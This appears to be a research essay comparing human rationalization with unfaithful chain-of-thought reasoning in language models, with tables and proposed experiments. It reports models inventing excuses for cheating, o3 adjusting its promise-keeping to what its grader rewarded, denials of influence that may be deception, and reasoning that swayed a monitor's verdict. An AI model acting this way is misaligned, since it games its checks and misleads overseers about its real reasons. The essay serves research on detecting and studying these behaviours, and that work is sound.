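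If the preference comes from reward, the experimenter can reverse the training instead of the prompt. Howe and Carroll's oppositely rewarded copies already gave opposite recommendations. The experimenter could next give both copies the same rules and flawed arguments. A third copy, trained for just as long on an unrelated reward, would show which changes come from training in general. The experimenter should also ask each copy factual questions, such as how likely the treasure is to exist. If their answers differ, the copies may be reasoning fairly from different beliefs.

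Testing versions of a model saved during training can show when a habit appeared. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two large reward-training runs and measured how well a monitor could infer facts about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. This improved early in training and then changed little. But a total score can stay the same while the underlying habits change. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B had the same number of unmentioned biases on loan applications as a related model without its reasoning training, but the biases were different.

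### Ruling out other explanations

Rationalization can resemble an honest mistake, a reasonable response to a hint, or an answer the model already knew. The table shows what each should look like.

| | Does the answer follow the favoured side? | How does the model judge flawed arguments? | What does the probe find before the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | By one standard | Perhaps an answer, the same in both versions |
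| Reasonable use of a hint | Yes, as far as the source is reliable | By one standard | Perhaps an answer that depends on the hint |
| Ordinary early knowledge | No | By one standard | An answer, the same in both versions |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes, further than the evidence justifies | More leniently if they favour its side | No settled answer |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Yes, further than the evidence justifies | Often more leniently if they favour its side | An answer that reverses with the favoured side |

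Running the reversal test repeatedly rules out honest error and early knowledge, since neither depends on which side the model has been led to favour. The experimenter can rule out reasonable use of a hint by telling the model how reliable the hint's source is. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, so the model has no good reason to move toward its answer. The flawed-argument test shows whether the favoured side also affects how the model weighs reasons.

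The probe helps to separate motivated reasoning from post-hoc rationalization, and Macar and colleagues offer another kind of evidence. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they took reasoning produced with a hint and placed it after the same question without the hint, but they used only the opening sentences and had the model continue. The more sentences they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. One would expect this if many small choices had slanted the argument. But a model that had already decided on its answer could also build its case gradually, so the test works best alongside a probe.

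If a model's reasoning doesn't mention an influence, the experimenter can ask afterwards whether the hint or the user's identity affected the answer. If the model says yes, its original reasoning was incomplete. If it says no but the reversal test shows that it did, the denial is either confabulation or deception, and these six tests cannot distinguish the two. OpenAI found that such follow-up questions made influences easier to detect, especially when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply as well as the reply.

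### Why not reward models for passing?

A developer who finds rationalization will want to train it away, and the test scores are a convenient training signal. Training on them could teach the model to pass the tests without making its reasoning fairer.

Suppose 20 of every 100 responses contain rationalizations and a probe catches 16 of them. If the developer discards those 16 and trains the model to imitate the remaining 84, about 5% of the training examples still contain rationalizations, all of a kind the probe misses. Training will therefore reduce the rationalization that the probe detects more than it reduces rationalization overall.

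Rewarding a model for mentioning influences could teach it to mention them whether or not they affected its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give detailed explanations of its behaviour, then asked it why it had agreed with a user's opinion. Before training, it almost never named that opinion as the reason. After training, it named the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, and in 82% of those where it had not. A test that counted only omissions would show a large improvement, although the explanations were barely more informative. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers could end up training models to mention hints instead of reporting what influenced them.

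Mayne and colleagues suggest using their measure of how well an explanation helps observers predict a model's behaviour as a training reward. This is a better target, because an explanation that names a false cause should lead observers to wrong predictions. But the explanations that Karvonen and colleagues trained helped weaker observers and misled stronger ones, since they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. If a weak observer provided the reward, training might favour explanations that were convincing rather than accurate.

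Training only the model's answers to follow-up questions is probably safer. Karvonen and colleagues did this while penalising changes to the model's responses in ordinary conversations, and its usual behaviour stayed almost the same. The developer would still need tests that were not used in training, with different cases and a different probe, to find out whether the model had become more honest about its reasons or only better at the training task.

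## How far does the comparison between people and models hold?

The six tests can show that a model's reasons change to suit a favoured conclusion, but not that this happens in the same way as in people. A model could give the same excuse as a person, word for word, even if almost everything that led to it was different.

| Point of comparison | People | Language models | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
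| Source of the preference | A goal, wish or feeling | Training history, or a cue in the prompt | Different source, sometimes a similar effect |
| When it acts | While the person reasons | Reward acts during training and leaves a tendency behind | Partly similar |
| Limit of plausibility | People often drop a conclusion they cannot defend | Models sometimes do, and sometimes defend it with nonsense | Uncertain |
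| Access to one's earlier words | An incomplete memory | The full text, available at every step | Different |
| Effect of the stated reasons | They can change later beliefs and choices | They can change the answer, usually only within one conversation | Fairly close |
| Audience | Other people, and oneself | A user or grader, or nobody in particular | Little evidence |

### Wishes and training histories

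A person's goals depend on what they believe and need. A woman who drinks a lot of coffee may find fault with a study of its dangers, but she has less reason to once she quits. The gambling model may have only a habit rather than a goal, like the one reward training gave a version of Claude of mentioning chocolate. If so, it would probably keep recommending gambles even if told that gambles no longer earned a reward.

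The late version of o3 behaved most as if it had a goal, since whether it kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But it often stated openly what it was doing. The clearest rationalizations so far come from small models such as Llama, whose preferences may be no more than habits.

This weakens the comparison with human motivated reasoning more than the comparison with human rationalization. Cushman thinks people often rationalize actions that came from habit, instinct or social norms. They explain a habit as though it had been a decision, and the gambling model may do the same.

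The timing also differs. A wish biases a person's reasoning as they think, and a new wish can bias it differently the next day. The gambling model was rewarded only during training, which changed its network, and the resulting bias will probably last until someone trains it again. A hint is closer to the human case because it affects a single answer, though the model has no stake in that answer.

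### How absurd can the reasons get?

Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed within the limit Kunda describes in people when it stuck to the square root it had worked out. Other models have gone much further than a sensible person would. Howe and Carroll found that their models' reasoning became more strained as training went on. Kunda's neutral observer would hardly accept one model's conclusion that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the essay would anger people, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

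People who argue badly risk looking foolish, but a model is penalized for bad arguments only if someone scores them. How far a model will rationalize may therefore depend on how strict its graders were. An experimenter could look for the limit by strengthening the evidence against a trained preference step by step and recording when the model abandons that preference.

### Memory, reasons and readers

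The comparison is weakest for memory, because most of the models Wu tested could catch a swapped choice by rereading the conversation. The comparison holds better for access to the causes of a choice, since neither the loan model nor the shoppers in the stocking experiment named what had influenced them.

In both people and models, stated reasons can have real effects. Arguing for a swapped political answer changed people's attitudes, and the loan model's old reasoning preserved many of its decisions. The change in attitudes lasted at least a week, while a model's reasons normally disappear with the conversation. They last only if developers train a model on the text, as Koghuashvili did.

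An audience affects how people rationalize and what they choose. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, in a published reply to Cushman, point to experiments in which people rationalized less when their actions were private. They also describe a study in which people had to justify their consumer choices. This made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture tends to approve of.

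Models can persuade a reader without having learned to. Howe and Carroll had a small monitor judge whether a model had obeyed its principles. In some cases, the monitor correctly spotted a violation from the answer alone but changed its verdict when it also saw the reasoning. These cases became more common during training, even on the dilemmas, where the reward depended on the model's recommendation and not on how convincing its argument was. An experimenter could test whether an audience affects a model's excuses by telling it in some runs that someone will read its reasoning and in others that no one will.

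Altay and Mercier add that giving a reason commits a person to it, because others think less of people who ignore their stated principles. GPT-5.2, which dropped its stated principle when the men and women changed places, had no reputation to lose between conversations.

### Three different claims

People who say that models rationalize like humans could mean that the outputs look alike, that the same functional pattern produces them, or that models and humans have the same kind of motive.

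The models' excuses for cheating and the loan model's double standard resemble people's rationalizations, but people may be poor judges of what that resemblance means. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) proposes that people evolved to treat fluent, responsive communication as a sign of agency, because until recently only living beings that had to keep themselves alive could produce it. If so, people will keep seeing agency in a chatbot's text even when they know it has no mind. This is a hypothesis, not a finding, but it is a good reason not to infer a shared cause from similar wording.

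Models show the same functional pattern as people if something other than the evidence favours a conclusion and the reasons they give change to support it. Testing for this requires an experiment that changes something and measures the effect. The experiments on the loan model and the cosine problem did this, and they establish the pattern only for the models and tasks tested. Other results do not fit the human pattern. Gemma gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer, and models without personas did not reproduce the results of four political experiments on people.

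There is much less evidence that people and models share a kind of motive. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models and found that each had consistent preferences between entities across two methods of measurement. Without being told to act on these preferences, the models gave donation advice that matched them and refused requests more often when the requests concerned entities they liked less.

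The models' preferences had little effect on their performance. On a question-answering test, two models were more accurate when the task involved an entity they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex tasks that required the models to act somewhat independently. By contrast, people solved the card puzzle far more often when they had a reason to want the rule to be false.

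This doesn't rule out motives, since a good doctor may treat patients she dislikes as carefully as the rest. But a preference that affects a model's advice and not its effort could also be a set of learned associations about what to recommend. None of these experiments gives evidence about whether a model feels anything.

### Does "motivation" add anything?

A sceptic could describe the gambling model without psychological terms. Its trainers rewarded it for recommending gambles, so it recommends gambles, and the text it writes beforehand is the kind that usually precedes such a recommendation. If this description predicts everything the model does, "motivation" is only another name for a trained tendency, and the word may lead readers to imagine a wish that isn't there.

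The training text makes the problem worse because it contains so many excuses that a model could produce convincing ones without anything like the process that produces them in people. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (CRS, 2025) describes language models as cultural technologies, like writing and printing, and as closer to a new form of information retrieval than to minds. On this view, the gambling model's excuse is a human excuse from the training text, adapted to a new case.

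The word "reasoning" is itself disputed when applied to models. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the science as far from settled, although it reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt in May 2026. A correct proof does not show that the model's chain of thought describes how it found the proof.

Philosophical work on introspection raises a similar doubt about models' self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the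 report. They think Gemini's account mimicked how human writers describe their work.

Comșa and Shanahan are more generous about a second case, which involves a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. An older Gemini model running at a low temperature correctly inferred from its consistent, unsurprising recent answers that the setting was low. They call this a minimal example of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the model's report. But anyone who read the same answers could have drawn the same conclusion, so the case is weak by Nisbett and Wilson's standard.

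Mimicry does not cleanly separate models from people. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the shopper who praises the quality of the stockings is also giving a standard reason, though presumably, unlike the model, the shopper believes it.

### The functional reply

One reply is to define the terms by what a system does. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) does this, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may describe a system in mental terms if this helps us predict and explain its behaviour. The paper calls an explanation "coherent" if its steps are consistent with one another and "grounded" if the cause it gives matches what can be observed. We can check both without deciding whether the model is conscious. "Motivated reasoning" can be used in the same way if it means a bias in the reasoning and not a feeling.

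A model trained on human text may also learn more than its wording. Anthropic points out that to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 accurately, a model must have learned how multiplication works. Likewise, to predict how someone will defend a bad decision in an unfamiliar situation, a model may have to represent the decision and search for facts that support it. It would then have learned the functional pattern itself by imitation. The model worked backward in the cosine problem, which suggests that this can happen.

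*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns" rather than starting from human psychology. Betley argues that good science often depends on having the right concepts, and that the current ones are probably holding back alignment research. Betley suggests that concepts more useful for understanding, predicting and aligning models might correspond more closely to how training works. The paper borrows its definition of a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". Certain contexts can activate a pattern, and training can increase or decrease its influence, which is the degree to which the model would have acted differently without it.

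In these terms, the gambling model might have one pattern that makes it favour any option described as a gamble and another that makes it find reasons for whatever it is about to recommend. Reward strengthened the first, while the second may have come from human text. The term "motivated reasoning" covers both, but separating them suggests different experiments on each. Suppressing the preference for gambles should make the model recommend fewer of them, while suppressing the search for reasons should make its arguments less one-sided without changing its recommendations.

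The sceptic's phrase "trained tendency to gamble" doesn't predict that the arguments will be one-sided, or that a model will find a new excuse when someone refutes the old one. A longer phrase, such as "trained tendency to gamble and to write supporting reasons", does, but then the two sides disagree mainly about which words are less misleading. "Motivated reasoning" is shorter and connects the behaviour to decades of useful experiments, but it also suggests a wish. "Cognitive pattern" avoids that suggestion, but it explains no more than "motivation" does if researchers infer the pattern only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Betley's vocabulary will be most useful where researchers can find the computation and change it.

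### Can invented reasons be useful?

Cushman argues that rationalization can improve a person's thinking, though most psychologists treat it as a fault. Instincts, habits and norms affect what people do without passing through their beliefs and desires, but they still carry information, because evolution, experience or culture shaped them. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct, then concludes that snakes are dangerous. She formed this belief afterward, so it is a false explanation of why she recoiled, but the belief itself is true, and she can now use it to make plans. Cushman calls such a rationalization a "useful fiction".

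In another of Cushman's examples, pregnant women in Fiji follow a taboo against certain seafood, most of which is toxic. A woman who supposes that she avoids it because it is dangerous can infer that she shouldn't give it to her baby either, which she couldn't infer from the taboo alone.

Other researchers doubted how often this works. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg accepted that habits may be a good guide where people get plenty of feedback, as in driving to work, but they didn't think the same was true of rare decisions, such as how much to save for retirement. Someone might save little because older colleagues do, and invent a sensible reason for it without noticing that those colleagues have a more generous pension. Altay and Mercier thought rationalization mainly protects people's reputations, and noted that it often makes beliefs less accurate. Walter Veit, Daniel Dennett and others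 were more sympathetic, and suggested that a rationalization can be false about the mechanism behind someone's behaviour and still capture a real pattern in it.

In response, Cushman separates self-serving rationalization, which makes people look good, from "self-benefitting" rationalization, which helps them reason. Cushman also accepts that the effects in standard experiments are usually small. In one experiment, people tricked into thinking they had chosen Greece over Thailand, or the reverse, changed their preferences by only 0.06 points on a 6-point scale. But the supposed choice was random, so they had nothing to learn from it.

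The psychologist Wim De Neys gives an example that is closer to a model's early answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People who correctly say that the ball costs 5 cents often cannot explain why at first, then find a sound reason after a moment's thought. Their reasoning comes after the answer, but it makes explicit what they had grasped only intuitively.

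A model that immediately recognizes that no one had an iPhone at Iwo Jima could benefit in the same way, because writing out the dates gives it something to use in later steps. How likely its subsequent reasons are to be true depends on what determined the early answer.

Suppose a model starts with even odds on a premise, and its early answer is nine times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the early answer raises the premise's probability to 90%. But if a gambling model recommends the gamble equally often whether or not the path is safe, the likelihood ratio is 1. Its recommendation then contains no information about safety, so a claim about safety that it infers from the recommendation is no better than a guess.

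This matches the Weinbergs' point about feedback. If developers reward a model for correct answers to varied mathematical problems, its early answers may well be worth explaining. If they reward a fixed preference or agreement with the user, a rationalization can extract little from those answers. Even when the early answer is right, a reader should not treat reasons derived from it as independent support until someone has checked them. The benefit also differs from the one Cushman describes, because the model cannot use its new premise in another conversation unless developers train it on what it wrote.

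### What does the comparison predict?

If models and people share a functional pattern, findings about people should predict how models behave.

| Prediction from research on people | Result in models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons bend more when a question is ambiguous | Hints changed more answers on commonsense questions than on algebra | Partly confirmed |
| The same evidence seems weaker when its conclusion is unwelcome | The loan model judged identical finances differently, but no one has run the full flawed-argument test | Partly confirmed |
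| False reasons are as fluent as true ones | Explanations stayed coherent when they were wrong | Partly confirmed |
| Arguing for a side changes later judgements | GPT-4o's ratings moved toward its essay, but models' ratings also moved toward essays supplied by the user | Confirmed, but the cause is disputed |
| Instructions to be fair do little | Telling models to ignore race and gender moved their answers further from the blinded ones | Confirmed in this test |
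| Imagining the opposite result removes the bias | None | Untested |
| Reasoners resist advice against their view | Gemma gave such advice too much weight | Contradicted in this test |
| Reasoners miss a swapped choice | Most models caught nearly every swap while their choice and reasons were visible | Mostly contradicted |
| Self-explanations are no better than an outsider's | They were slightly better in one study and no better in another | Mixed |
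| Reasoners rationalize more for an audience | None | Untested |

The result on ambiguity has another explanation. A model can work out an algebra problem and reject the hint, but it has less to check a commonsense answer against. Mirtaheri and Belkin also compared types of hint. A data tag had the weakest effect, an expert's opinion had a stronger one, and an answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply had the strongest. This fits the human tendency to defend an earlier choice, although the prompt with the inserted reply also asked the model to explain its reasoning. A cleaner test of ambiguity would copy the experiment on vague and well-defined traits. The experimenter would give the gambling model the same dilemma twice, once with "safe" undefined and once with a definition, such as "certain to leave the user no worse off". If the model exploits ambiguity, the definition should reduce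 its excuses and perhaps its gambles.

Some of the evidence on fluency comes from Chacón Sartori, who had models choose settings for compilers (programs that translate code into a form a computer can run) and for training neural networks. On the task where the causes were harder to observe, the models' choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. On the other task, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the choices succeeded. The explanations were coherent on both tasks. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, since the 61-point difference between them has an error range of 33 to 91 points. Unlike Johansson and colleagues, who studied people, Chacón Sartori did not compare the wording of true and false explanations in detail.

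Confirmed predictions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because models may have been trained on descriptions of the original experiments. Palminteri's *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology* lists this contamination among the problems of using psychological methods on models. A model trained on accounts of the death penalty studies could reproduce their results by imitation. Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing new cases, but a model can still apply a human pattern from its training text to them. A stronger test would compare two copies of a model that were rewarded for opposite conclusions. Both would have learned from the same human text, so if each found fault only with the arguments against its own rewarded conclusion, imitation alone could not explain the difference.
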